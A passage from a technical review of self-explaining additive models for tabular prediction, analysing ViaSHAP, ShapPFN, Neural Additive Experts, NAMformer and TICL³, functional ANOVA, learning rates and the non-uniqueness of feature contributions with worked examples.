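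FastSHAP, an earlier method, trains a second network on the same kind of error to explain a predictor that is already trained and stays fixed. ViaSHAP differs mainly in that its loss can change the predictor as well as the explanation.

Training minimizes the prediction loss plus a weighted Shapley loss. Alkhatib and colleagues set the weight to 10 and used 32 masked copies of each row. After training, a single pass through the network gives both the prediction and the contributions. The default version has no baseline term, so a row with every feature hidden should score zero, which means even odds when there are two classes. A variant that learns a constant baseline performed about the same. A version with interventional removal, which averages over 128 background rows, predicted worse on 13 of 14 datasets.

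### What a Shapley loss of zero implies

Alkhatib and colleagues state as a theorem that the global optimum of the Shapley loss gives the exact Shapley values of the network's predictions. Their proof takes the loss to be zero at the optimum, and therefore zero for every row and every set of features. That assumption is much stronger than it looks. For the set containing only feature $i$, zero loss means

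$$\phi_i(x)=F(0,\dots,0,x_i,0,\dots,0)-F(\mathbf{0}).$$

The right-hand side depends on no value in the row except $x_i$. Each contribution is therefore a function of its own feature, and their sum, the score, is strictly additive. So the Shapley loss is zero only for strictly additive models. This also holds for interventional and conditional removal, because the expected score given only $x_i$ is still a function of $x_i$. Conversely, if a strictly additive model's curves are zero at the average, hiding a feature removes exactly its own contribution, so the loss is zero.

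The theorem is correct for these models, but none of them needs context-dependent contributions. They include a network that outputs zero for every row. The proof doesn't apply to a network that has learned an interaction.

A weaker version of the claim is true. The prediction loss depends only on the sum of the contributions, so for fixed network scores, only the Shapley loss affects how each score is split among the features. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among contributions with the correct total, the Shapley values minimise this weighted squared error. A sufficiently flexible network at the optimum of the joint objective would therefore output the Shapley values of its own scores if the fully hidden row has a score of zero. Otherwise, every contribution is off by an equal share of that row's score.

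The product at the point (1, 1) shows both effects. The score is 1, but hiding either feature makes it 0. For contributions $a$ and $1-a$, the average squared error over the two single-feature sets is $\tfrac12[a^2+(1-a)^2]$. This is 0.5 for the split (1, 0) and reaches its minimum of 0.25 when each feature gets half. The loss is therefore lowest at the Shapley values, but it is still 0.25 there because the features interact.

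In joint training, the network can reduce this charge by weakening the interaction. Suppose the outcome is exactly $x_1x_2$, the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the prediction loss is the squared error. If the Shapley loss has weight $\lambda$, the best possible network has the score

$$F(x)=\frac{4}{4+\lambda}\,x_1x_2.$$

The network learns 80 percent of the interaction with a weight of 1, 29 percent with a weight of 10, and about 2 percent with a weight of 200. Its contributions are still exact Shapley values, but for a model with a much weaker interaction than the data contain.

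Real classifiers seem less sensitive to the weight than the example above. Alkhatib and colleagues found that the weight hardly affected accuracy until it exceeded about 200, when the network stopped learning properly. However, they measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how the scores rank the cases. Shrinking the product in the example leaves the ranking unchanged, so the area would stay the same despite the loss of 71 percent of the interaction. Interactions may also be weak in many of their 25 datasets. They plotted training for six of the datasets. On most of these, the weighted Shapley loss quickly fell below the prediction loss, but on a dataset about theorem proving it stayed at a level set by the weight.

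Alkhatib and colleagues also consider training that doesn't reach zero loss. Their argument limits the contribution of a feature the network ignores to about twice the square root of the remaining loss. A loss of 0.01 would allow a contribution of about 0.2 for such a feature. The last line of their proof gives the limit as twice the loss itself, which doesn't follow.

### ShapPFN, stage by stage

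ViaSHAP requires training a new network for every table. ShapPFN, by Sena and Azevedo, avoids this by applying the same idea in a tabular foundation model. The aim is to explain predictions faster. On 14 tables with few features, KernelSHAP took 610 seconds on average to explain 50 predictions, while ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds.

1. A feature encoder standardises each column, clips extreme values and turns every cell of the table into a vector of 96 numbers. A target encoder makes similar vectors for the labels.
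2. Three transformer layers update these vectors through attention, an operation in which each vector takes in a weighted mixture of others. Each layer first mixes information between the features of a row and then between rows. The labelled rows exchange information with one another but take none from the test rows, which are the ones to predict.
3. The BaseDecoder averages the final label vectors of the labelled rows and converts the result into one base score per class. All test rows share these base scores.
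4. The ShapDecoder takes the final vector of each feature in a test row and outputs one number per class. These numbers form the feature's contribution vector.
5. The network adds the base scores and all the contribution vectors to get the class scores.

TabPFN-style models normally compute the prediction from the vector that stands for the test row's missing label. ShapPFN computes it from the test row's feature vectors instead. Each of these vectors also contains information about the row's other features and the labelled rows, so the contribution of an applicant's income can change when someone adds a labelled row to the table, even if the applicant's own data stays the same.

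The Shapley consistency loss constrains how the ShapDecoder splits the score. It samples sets of features and replaces the features outside each set with values from randomly chosen rows (interventional removal). For each set, it averages the score over several replacements and compares this average with the base score plus the contributions of the features in the set. It weights the squared differences as in KernelSHAP.

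The sets range in size from one feature to all but one, so the loss never directly compares the base score with the average output when every feature is hidden. Only the small sets link the two, and they do so indirectly.

The zero-loss derivation applies here too. For a given labelled table, the consistency loss can reach zero only if the score is strictly additive in the features of the test row. In Sena and Azevedo's tuning runs, the area under the ROC curve on the validation tables fell from 0.829 at a loss weight of 1, the weight they chose, to 0.798 at 10 and 0.777 at 50. This drop would be expected if the network gave up interactions to reduce the loss, but agreement with KernelSHAP also got worse at a weight of 50, so training may simply have gone badly.

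Pretraining used 256,000 synthetic tables, all with two classes, two to five features and at most 200 rows. The Shapley loss therefore shaped the contributions only on very narrow tables, although Sena and Azevedo later made predictions for tables with more than 70 columns. The loss also lengthened pretraining from about 250 seconds to 3,000.

### Neural Additive Experts

In *Neural Additive Experts*, the candidate outputs for each feature come from several small expert networks that see only that feature. For feature $i$, the contribution is a weighted average of the experts' outputs,

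$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_k r_{ik}(x)\,g_{ik}(x_i),$$

where $g_{ik}$ is the curve of expert $k$. The weights $r_{ik}$ are positive and sum to one, and a gate computes them from the whole row. The contribution therefore always lies between the lowest and the highest of the experts' curves.

In a model of Californian house prices, the upper and lower bounds on longitude's contribution are far apart between −120 and −119 degrees, and most houses are near the lower bound. A plot of the gate's response to latitude shows that this is because coastal houses get a higher contribution than inland houses at the same longitude. The bounds hold for any input, including combinations of feature values that don't appear in the data.

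A penalty on the variance among a feature's experts controls how far apart their curves can be. As its weight grows, the experts converge on a single curve, the gate no longer has any effect, and the model becomes strictly additive. The paper's additivity score is the share of the variance in a contribution that its own feature explains, averaged over features. On the housing data, the score was 0.52 without the penalty, 0.56 at the recommended weight of 0.1, 0.90 at a weight of 10 and 1.00 at 100, while the prediction error rose from 0.45 to 0.58. At the recommended weight, nearly half of the variance in a contribution comes from other features, on average.

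The range doesn't determine which feature gets credit for an interaction. The paper's proof that the model can represent pair terms puts $x_1x_2$ entirely in the first feature's contribution and leaves the second feature's at zero. One expert outputs $Cx_1$ and another $-Cx_1$, for some constant $C$ larger than any value of $x_2$, and the gate mixes them according to $x_2$. The product could just as easily go in the second feature's contribution, and without the penalty, the training objective favors neither option.

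The penalty somewhat favors dividing the product evenly between two features with the same distribution. Because it squares the distance between experts, an even split halves the penalty in this construction. This split agrees with the Shapley value, but only because of the symmetry. At a weight of 0.1, the preference is probably weak.

The paper argues that such a model is easier to inspect than one with pair terms because it needs only one plot per feature and no heat maps. This is true of the ranges, but to find out why a particular house is at the bottom of its range, one has to look at the gate, which has a separate set of weights for every ordered pair of features.

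### Shape functions next to a transformer

One can also avoid dividing interactions among features. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, keep an ordinary shape function for each feature and put everything else into one extra term:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+G(x_1,\dots,x_K).$$

The NAMformer model first turns each feature into a vector, or embedding. For each feature, a one-layer network maps this embedding to $f_i$. A transformer takes all the embeddings together and outputs $G$. The two parts are trained together, and the feature networks add fewer than 5,000 parameters to the transformer.

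The individual contributions are as easy to plot as those of a neural additive model, but $G$ must be added to them to get the score. When $G$ is large for a row, a reader can learn little about the prediction from the curves. The split between the curves and the joint term is again arbitrary, because adding any function of $x_1$ to $f_1$ and subtracting it from $G$ leaves every prediction the same. The transformer could therefore produce the whole score through $G$ while the curves stay flat or take on misleading shapes.

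Thielmann and colleagues apply feature dropout to both the curves and the joint term to prevent this. When only $f_k$ remains, its best prediction is the average outcome among cases with the same value of feature $k$, which they call the marginal effect. If the outcome is the product of two independent features with mean zero, both marginal effects are zero, and $G$ contains the whole product.

They also show that each curve differs from its marginal effect by at most twice the model's overall training risk, under an assumption about how the risk is distributed over the dropout patterns. Without that assumption, the bound is the overall risk divided by the probability that $f_k$ is the sole surviving term. If the terms drop out independently with probability 0.1, the value used in their simulations, a given curve is alone in 0.09 percent of training steps with three features and in about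 one step per billion with nine. The guarantee is therefore very weak for realistic tables.

Dropout may still work for another reason. The joint term is absent in roughly one step out of ten, and in most of those steps the model has to predict from several curves together. That should push the curves towards the best additive fit, which matches the marginal effects up to a constant when features are independent, but not when they are correlated. For example, if $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and the outcome is $x_1$, each marginal effect equals the full outcome, so adding them would count it twice.

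### A linear rule for each query

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, require the contributions to come from a linear formula. Their method, TICL³, uses the tabular foundation model TabICLv2 to help construct the formula, but the formula makes the final prediction.

The foundation model first predicts class probabilities for all the training rows, without seeing the label of the row in question. TICL³ fits an elastic net to these probabilities, which gives one set of coefficients for the whole table. For a new row, it finds the 400 training rows whose internal representations in the foundation model are most similar to that of the new row. It then fits a second elastic net to the errors of the first one on these neighbours, giving more weight to closer ones. Adding the two sets of coefficients gives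 the linear rule for this row. The contribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x)=w_i(x)\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i),$$

its coefficient times its distance from the training average. The score equals the sum of these contributions and a baseline term that also depends on the row. The method clips the class scores to the range from 0 to 1 and rescales them into probabilities, which the contributions do not decompose.

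For the product $x_1x_2$, this constraint and the Shapley loss give different results. Near (1, 1), the best linear approximation is $x_1+x_2-1$. If both features average zero, each contributes 1 and the baseline is −1, whereas the Shapley values are ½ each with a baseline of 0. The coefficients show how the score would respond to a small change, but part of the interaction is now in the baseline. Someone comparing two applicants' bar charts could overlook that the charts start from different baselines.

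In practice the fit may not be very local. Eisenberg and colleagues limited the training data to 1,600 rows in their experiments, so 400 neighbours were at least a quarter of the table.

The contributions also don't show why the method picked these neighbours or how it arrived at the coefficients. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a feature with a coefficient of zero can still affect the prediction by changing which rows count as similar. A small change in the input can also replace some neighbours and so change the whole explanation.

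Their ablations suggest that the choice of neighbours matters a great deal. On ten datasets, the elastic net for the whole table had an accuracy of 76 percent, and adding the local correction raised it to 90 percent. A version with only the local fit was just as accurate, but for 32 percent of the queries all of its contributions were zero, so the prediction came entirely from the neighbours' average and the explanation was empty. The combined method avoids empty explanations because it always includes the coefficients for the whole table, but this doesn't mean that its predictions depend any less on the neighbours.

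### Can an explanation encode the prediction?

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, raised a more general worry about training a predictor and its explanation together. They raised it for methods that explain a prediction by selecting a few important features. In these methods, a selector network receives the whole input and selects which features to keep, and a predictor network receives only those features. If the predictor is accurate, the selected features seem to be the ones that matter.

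But the selector can work out the answer itself and signal it to the predictor through its choice of features. Jethani and colleagues trained one such method, L2X, to classify handwritten digits from a single selected pixel, and it was 96 percent accurate. One pixel's value can't show which digit an image contains, but the selector can pick one location for every 3 and another for every 7, and the predictor can learn what each location means. They also prove that the best solution never selects more than one feature under three common conditions: the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective rewards selecting fewer features.

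Additive networks have no selector and no second network that must learn a code, which in one respect makes encoding easier. The network computes each contribution from the whole row, so it can calculate the full score and assign it to any one feature. The final addition then recovers the score without any training. For example, the split $(x_1x_2,\ 0)$ assigns the full score to the first feature.

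The optimality proof doesn't carry over, though, because it depends on a reward for selecting few features, and the additive designs above have no similar reward for keeping few nonzero contributions. Their training permits encoding but doesn't favour it. Adding a penalty that pushes contributions to exactly zero, so that the bar charts have fewer bars, could make training favour encoding.

Jethani and colleagues also describe a less obvious failure, which seems more likely in additive networks. A selector can leave out a feature that mainly determines which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, cardiac imaging is informative about the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the image and then leave the value out, because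 the choice of image already reveals whether troponin is abnormal.

A context-dependent contribution can hide troponin's effect in the same way. Suppose the score equals the imaging result (1 for bad, 0 for clear) if troponin is abnormal, and the X-ray result otherwise. A patient with abnormal troponin, bad imaging and a clear X-ray has a score of 1. The network could assign all of it to imaging and nothing to troponin. This could easily happen in Neural Additive Experts, where the gate can use troponin to choose the expert for imaging.

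The Shapley loss detects this, because it compares the contributions with the score when some features are hidden. Let a hidden feature take its normal or clear value. With three features, all six sets have equal weight:

| Features shown | Score | Sum if imaging gets all the credit | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| X-ray | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Troponin | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Imaging, X-ray | 0 | 1 | ½ |
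| Imaging, troponin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X-ray, troponin | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Mean squared error | | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Dividing the credit equally between imaging and troponin halves the error, so training favors an equal split. The remaining 0.17 comes from the interaction between the two features, and the network can lower it only by making the score depend less on their combination.

This answers a large part of the objection. If a network puts its whole score into the contribution of $x_1$, that contribution has to match the score of a row in which only $x_1$ is visible. That row contains no information about the other features, so the match must fail whenever they matter, even if the network responds unusually to masked rows.

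The prediction loss applies only to complete rows, so it can't ensure that the scores of masked rows reflect how the model treats real ones. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) show in *Hide&Seek* that the way features are hidden matters for selector methods. If a hidden feature always takes the same value, such as zero, a jointly trained network can learn what that value means. They give the example of ice cream sales that depend on whether the temperature is above 25 degrees. If the selector hides the temperature on every hot day, the predictor can infer from the zero that the day is hot.

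Ellinson and colleagues replace hidden values with random draws from each feature's own distribution. A network could exploit these draws only by learning how the features normally occur together and detecting odd combinations. They found no such leakage in their experiments, even with strongly correlated features, but they can rule it out in theory only for draws that take the visible features into account.

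By this standard, ViaSHAP is more exposed than ShapPFN, because it hides features by setting them to their exact average, which continuous features rarely equal in real rows. ShapPFN fills them in with values from randomly chosen rows. The analogy is loose, because ViaSHAP's masks are random and don't depend on the row, so they can't encode information about it. At most, the network could learn separate behaviour for masked rows, and its contributions would then be Shapley values of that behaviour.

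Comparing the contributions with KernelSHAP wouldn't reveal this, because KernelSHAP runs the same network on the same kind of masked rows. EVAL-X, a method Jethani and colleagues propose for checking selectors, avoids the problem by training a separate model to predict the outcome from random subsets of the features, so that model can't learn the selector's code. A similar test for an additive network could use the separate model to score rows with hidden features. However, a mismatch would be harder to interpret than for a selector, because two equally accurate models can rely on different features.

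## Theory: what a sum of single-feature effects cannot represent

Demand for hire bikes follows one daily pattern on workdays and another at weekends. A strictly additive model has a single curve for the hour and can only shift it up or down for the type of day, so it must compromise between the two patterns. On one bike-hire dataset, Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, found that this kind of model left 17 percent of the variance in demand unexplained, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary network. Functional ANOVA, a decomposition from statistics, shows where the extra error comes from.

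### Variance shares of independent features

Functional ANOVA writes a function of $d$ features as a constant plus terms for single features, pairs, triples and so on:

$$F(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\cdots+f_{1\ldots d}(x).$$

The constant $f_0$ is the average of $F$. If the features are independent, $f_i(x_i)$ is the average of $F$ among cases with the value $x_i$ for feature $i$, minus $f_0$. The pair term is the average of $F$ among cases with given values of both features, minus the constant and the two single-feature terms. Higher terms follow the same pattern.

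*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) reviews the case of independent features, where the terms are uncorrelated with one another and their variances add up to the variance of $F$. The strictly additive model with the smallest squared error then consists of the constant and the single-feature terms, because all the other terms are uncorrelated with every function of a single feature. Its error is the combined variance of those other terms.

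Suppose $F=x_1+x_1x_2$, where the features are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. The single-feature term $x_1$ and the pair term $x_1x_2$ each have variance 1, so the best additive model explains half of the variance of $F$.

The shares depend on the data as well as on the formula. For $F=x_1x_2$ with the same features, an additive model explains none of the variance. If both features have mean 3 instead, the product is $9+3z_1+3z_2+z_1z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the features' deviations from their means. The single-feature terms now have a total variance of 18 and the pair term still has a variance of 1, so the additive model misses only about 5 percent of the variance.

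The link function also affects what a sum can represent. If both features are always positive, a log link lets the model represent the product $x_1x_2$ exactly, using the sum $\log x_1+\log x_2$. But a link function only stretches or compresses the scale of the score, so it can't make the same increase in $x_1$ raise the prediction for some cases and lower it for others. A product does this when $x_2$ can be positive or negative.

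### A product of correlated features

Now let $y=x_1x_2$, where both features are standard normal and have correlation $r$. Among cases with a given $x_1$, the average of $x_2$ is $rx_1$, so the average outcome is $rx_1^2$. A curve for $x_1$ alone can therefore predict part of the product.

To find the best additive fit, try the curves $c(x_1^2-1)$ and $c(x_2^2-1)$, plus the average outcome $r$. The error of the best fit must average zero at every value of $x_1$, since otherwise a different curve for $x_1$ would improve it. Among cases with a given $x_1$, the curve for $x_2$ averages $cr^2(x_1^2-1)$. The condition is therefore

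$$r(x_1^2-1)=c(x_1^2-1)+cr^2(x_1^2-1),$$

which gives $c=r/(1+r^2)$. By symmetry, the same $c$ works for $x_2$. The fit is

$$\hat y=r+\frac{r}{1+r^2}(x_1^2-1)+\frac{r}{1+r^2}(x_2^2-1),$$

and it explains a share $4r^2/(1+r^2)^2$ of the variance:

| Correlation $r$ | Coefficient $c$ | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
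| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

At a correlation of 0.9, an additive model would lose almost no accuracy, even though the outcome is a pure product. This is because $x_1x_2=\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$. When the two features are nearly equal, the last term is close to zero, which leaves a sum of two curves, one for each feature.

The fitted curves are U-shaped, but the product has no U-shaped effects. With $x_2$ held fixed, the product is a straight line in $x_1$ with slope $x_2$, and these slopes average zero. If both features are 1, reversing the sign of $x_1$ changes the product from 1 to −1, while the additive prediction stays at 0.9. The U shape correctly describes the data, where a large $x_1$ usually comes with a large $x_2$ of the same sign, but it poorly predicts what happens when $x_1$ alone is changed.

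The additive model also fails if the correlation between the features changes. When fitted at $r=0.9$, it has a mean squared error of 0.02 on data like its training data. On data with uncorrelated features, its error is 2.8, while predicting zero for every case would give an error of 1.

Variance shares are no longer a reliable measure of the loss either. Enouen and Liu apply the same formulas to correlated features and discuss a common substitute for the variance shares, the covariance of each term with $F$. For the product at $r=0.9$, these covariances are 1.62 for each single-feature term and −1.43 for the pair term, and they add up to the total variance of 1.81. Adding a pair term to the additive model still removes its remaining error of 0.02, even though the pair term's covariance is negative.

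Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues use a different definition, which requires each term to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its features. With two features, the pair term then equals the error of the best additive fit, which accounts for 1.1 percent of the variance in this example. With three or more features, the pair term for $x_1$ and $x_2$ can still be correlated with a function of $x_3$, so the best additive model may differ from the sum of the single-feature terms.

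### What Shapley values can express

Enouen and Liu connect these decompositions to Shapley values with conditional removal. If $\tilde f_S$ is the term for the group of features $S$, computed from conditional averages, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\tilde f_S(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

Their first theorem is about how much of a function someone could reconstruct from its Shapley values. The procedure starts at one row, varies one feature at a time, records that feature's Shapley value, and adds up the resulting curves. It always identifies the right function if the candidate functions have only single-feature terms, but it can fail if the candidates include all of those functions plus some with interactions.

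For example, suppose the features are independent and average zero, and compare $x_1x_2$ with $(x_1+x_2)/2$. At (1, 1), both functions equal 1 and give each feature a Shapley value of ½. If $x_1$ varies while $x_2$ stays at 1, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $x_1/2$ for both functions, so the reconstruction is the same for both. The Shapley value of $x_2$ differs, because it stays at ½ for the sum but is $x_1/2$ for the product. The theorem is therefore less restrictive than it sounds, because the interaction that one explanation can't reveal can be found from several explanations that include the values of all features.

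Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature's Shapley value can also be zero because its effects cancel. With the same independent features, the function $2x_1x_2-x_1$ has a score of 1 at (1, 1). There, $x_1$ gets −1 from its single-feature term and +1 from its half of the pair term, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet setting $x_1$ to zero would remove the whole score.

The other theorem compares functions that have only single-feature terms with functions that a strictly additive model can represent. The two classes are the same when features are independent, but the first is strictly smaller when features are correlated.

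The function $F=x_1$, from Janzing and colleagues' example, shows why. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now standard normal with correlation $r$. Knowing $x_2$ helps predict $x_1$, so the term for $x_2$ is $rx_2$. The pair term must then be $-rx_2$ for the sum to equal $x_1$. Enouen and Liu call this a redundant interaction because it comes from information the features share. They call a real joint effect, as in the product, a synergistic interaction. The Shapley values are $x_1-\tfrac r2x_2$ and $\tfrac r2x_2$. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes the same pattern for linear models in general, where each Shapley value depends only on its own feature if the features are independent, but not if they are correlated.

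Both theorems extend to larger groups. The Faith-SHAP index assigns values to groups of up to $k$ features. These values combine the effects of those groups with interactions among more than $k$ features, just as Shapley values combine single-feature effects with pairwise interactions.

### Does a matching additive model make Shapley values trustworthy?

Enouen and Liu therefore recommend training a strictly additive model on a dataset to find out whether Shapley values are adequate for it. If that model easily matches the unrestricted one, in accuracy or in its predictions, Shapley explanations "can generally be trusted". If it falls well short, the explanations leave out too much.

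The recommendation doesn't follow from the theorems when features are correlated. The function $F=x_1$ is strictly additive, so it passes the test perfectly, but conditional Shapley values, unlike interventional ones, still give credit to $x_2$, which $F$ doesn't use.

The product of two correlated features is a harder case. Suppose a network has learned $x_1x_2$ exactly, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. An additive model explains 99 percent of the variance in the network's output, and its curve for $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.97 with the network's conditional Shapley values for $x_1$. Both results look reassuring, but reversing the sign of $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed would reverse the sign of the network's prediction and leave the additive model's prediction unchanged.

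Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence than similar predictions. Bordt and von Luxburg measured how much features interacted in several kinds of classifier on four datasets. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases, tended to be less accurate than a strictly additive model but contained a high degree of interaction. An additive model could therefore match or exceed its accuracy without representing those interactions, all of which the classifier's Shapley values spread over single features.

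Enouen and Liu tested an additive model that summed separate contributions from small image patches. On photographs of 200 bird species, it identified 33 percent correctly, compared with 65 percent for an unrestricted network. They acknowledge that a better additive design might narrow the gap, but much of it probably comes from combinations of patches, whose joint effects an additive model cannot represent.

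They are less convincing about which kind of interaction a gap in accuracy indicates. In data on forest cover, where altitude and soil type are correlated, the additive model was 72 percent accurate and a network was 80 percent accurate. They present this as strong evidence of a redundant interaction. But redundancy alone can't cause a gap, because a strictly additive model can represent functions such as $F=x_1$ however strongly the features are correlated. The eight-point gap must come from joint effects or from difficulties in training.

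A stricter test would be to shuffle each column of the table separately, which removes the correlations between columns, and compare the two models' predictions on the shuffled rows. For the product, their mean squared difference would rise from 0.02 to 2.8. But some shuffled rows combine values that never occur together, and a real network's output for such rows may be arbitrary.

### Faster learning in return

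Restricting a model to additive functions reduces the data it needs, because curves require far less data than a general surface. Let $s$ measure the smoothness of the function, roughly the number of derivatives it has, and let $n$ be the number of cases. With $d$ features and no further assumptions, the best achievable squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, proved that additive functions can be estimated at the single-feature rate, $n^{-2s/(2s+1)}$, however many features there are.

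With ten features and $s=2$, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 3,200 times as many cases for a general function and about 18 times as many for an additive one. Adding features to an additive function makes the error larger, since there are more curves to estimate, but doesn't change how fast the error shrinks as the number of cases grows.

If the true function isn't additive, Stone's estimates approach the closest additive function instead. More data removes the estimation error but not the error from ignoring interactions. With little data, an additive model can still predict better than an unrestricted one. Suppose, for illustration, that every unknown constant in the rates is 1 and that each of the ten curves adds its own error. With 1,000 cases, the estimation error is about 0.14 for the unrestricted model and 0.04 for the additive one, so the additive model predicts better if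 ignoring interactions adds less than 0.10 to its error. With 100,000 cases, that threshold falls to 0.036.

The fast rate can hold even when features are dependent. *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs* (Ferrere, Gamboa and Loubes, 2026) proves a rate of $d\,n^{-2s/(2s+1)}$ for dependent features whose joint density stays between two fixed positive limits. That condition excludes data in which some combinations of values never occur, such as tables where one feature nearly determines another.

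Ordinary networks can benefit from additive structure too. *Deep Neural Networks for Nonparametric Interaction Models with Diverging Dimension* (Bhattacharya, Fan and Mukherjee, 2023) cites a 2005 result that networks can reach the convergence rate for $k$ features if the true function has interactions among at most $k$ features, even if nobody specifies which ones interact. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) extends such guarantees to functions composed of several simpler ones, where the hardest component determines the rate. So if the true function is additive, an unrestricted network may learn almost as fast as an additive one, and the case for an additive design rests more on its readable curves. These guarantees are incomplete, though; Bhattacharya and colleagues, for instance, analyse the network with the smallest training error and leave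 open whether gradient descent finds it.

### What pair terms restore

For independent features, adding a pair term recovers exactly that pair's share of the variance. This is enough to represent $x_1x_2$, but it captures none of the variance of $x_1x_2x_3$ if the features average zero, because that product has only a three-way term. Such cases may be uncommon in practice. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues found that single-feature and pair terms often captured most of the variance in the outputs of trained models. On the bike data, Enouen and Liu needed 20 terms, each with at most three features, to reduce the unexplained variance to 6 percent, slightly less than the ordinary network left unexplained.

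The difficulty is the number of possible terms. A set of $d$ features forms $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, and the number of groups of $k$ features grows roughly as $d^k$. Twenty features form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* that an earlier network of this kind needed its terms listed in advance, so memory and computing time limited it to small groups. Their method searches for the terms during fitting.

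Each pair term is also harder to learn than a curve. For networks with one subnetwork per feature and one per pair, Bhattacharya and colleagues prove an error of order

$$d\,n^{-2s/(2s+1)}+\frac{d(d-1)}{2}\,n^{-2s/(2s+2)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and show that no method can do better in general. (They allow curves and pair terms to differ in smoothness, but here both have the same $s$.) With 20 features, 10,000 cases and $s=2$, and again with all constants set to 1, the curves contribute 0.013 to the error and the 190 pair terms contribute 0.41. Ten pair terms would contribute 0.02. A model with a few well-chosen pairs can therefore predict better than one with every pair, even if all the pairs have some real effect.

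### What context-dependent contributions give up

ViaSHAP and similar networks don't have this limit on what they can predict, because each contribution can depend on every feature in the row. Such a network can predict the product perfectly at any correlation. But it has to learn a function of all the features, with no guarantee of the one-dimensional rate, and it needs a further constraint, such as ViaSHAP's Shapley loss, to determine how the sum is split among the features.

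A strictly additive model leaves the interaction out of its prediction, whereas a context-dependent network includes it but mixes it with the single-feature effects in each feature's contribution, which makes it hard to see. If the contribution of $x_1$ differs between rows with the same value of $x_1$, other features must be affecting it, but a plot of these contributions doesn't show which ones.

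## Theory: when the contributions are uniquely determined

Even a strictly additive model can have more than one set of contributions. Two sets of curves that give the same score for every possible input describe the same model, so the choice between them is a matter of convention. But if they agree only on inputs like the training data, they are different models that are equally accurate on those inputs, and the choice can't be settled by a plotting convention.

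### Constants

Suppose two sets of curves, $f_i$ and $g_i$, give the same score for every combination of feature values. If only $x_1$ varies, only the values of $f_1$ and $g_1$ can change, so the difference between these two curves must be constant. The same argument works for every other feature. The curves are therefore uniquely determined, except that constants can be moved between them and the baseline term.

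Centring removes this freedom by requiring every curve to average zero over the data, which makes the baseline the average score. The contributions then depend on which data are used for centring. Suppose an uncentred risk curve is 2.0 at age 70 and averages 0.5 in the general population but 1.7 among hospital patients. Being 70 then contributes 1.5 in the first population and 0.3 in the second, although the model is the same. The difference between the contributions of any two ages is the same in both populations, so it is safer to compare points on one curve than the contributions of two features.

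### Duplicated features

The argument above requires each feature to vary while the others stay fixed. If a table contains the same column twice, neither copy ever varies without the other. A score of $2x$ can then be split into $x+x$, $2x+0$ or $10x-8x$, and centring doesn't help. At $x=1$, a bar chart of the last version shows two strong, opposing effects.

Statisticians call this concurvity. It occurs when a set of curves, not all constant, adds up to a constant on the data. Any multiple of these curves can then be added to the model without changing its predictions on that data. This can happen even when no two columns are identical. For example, if a table lists wages, other income and total income, a model can raise the slopes of the first two by any amount and lower the slope of the total by the same amount. Concurvity also includes curved relationships, such as one feature being the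 square of another.

The functions $10x_1-8x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ differ whenever $x_1 \neq x_2$. For example, at (1, 0) they give 10 and 1. When the features are near-duplicates, the data can therefore partly distinguish such functions. For two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.99, replacing $x_1+x_2$ with $10x_1-8x_2$ changes the predictions by 1.62 in mean square, which is large enough to affect training. Replacing it with $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$ changes them by only 0.005, so one feature can easily end up with three times the slope of the other.

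A penalty can make the contributions unique. Agarwal and colleagues use an output penalty that adds up the squared contributions. If two slopes must sum to 2, the sum of squares is lowest when both are 1. A penalty on absolute values would rule out (10, −8) but would not distinguish (1, 1) from (2, 0). The even split comes from the penalty, not from evidence in the data about the two features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that rankings of features can't avoid this problem. For example, the models $10x_1-8x_2$ and $-8x_1+10x_2$ are equally accurate. If features are ranked by the size of their contributions, a faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for the first model and $x_2$ first for the second, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the pair unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. ("Complete" here means that the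 ranking decides every pair, not that contributions sum to the score.) Averaging the curves of many models, as Agarwal and colleagues do, also leaves the pair unranked, because the average of these two models is $x_1+x_2$, which ties the features and describes neither model.

### Pair terms

The loan model above has a pair term that adds 0.8 when an applicant has both a short credit history and high debts. Another model adds 0.8 for a short history and 0.8 for high debts, and its pair term subtracts 0.8 when the applicant has either or both. The two models' scores are identical for every applicant, but each feature alone appears to have no effect in the first model's plots and a large effect in the second's.

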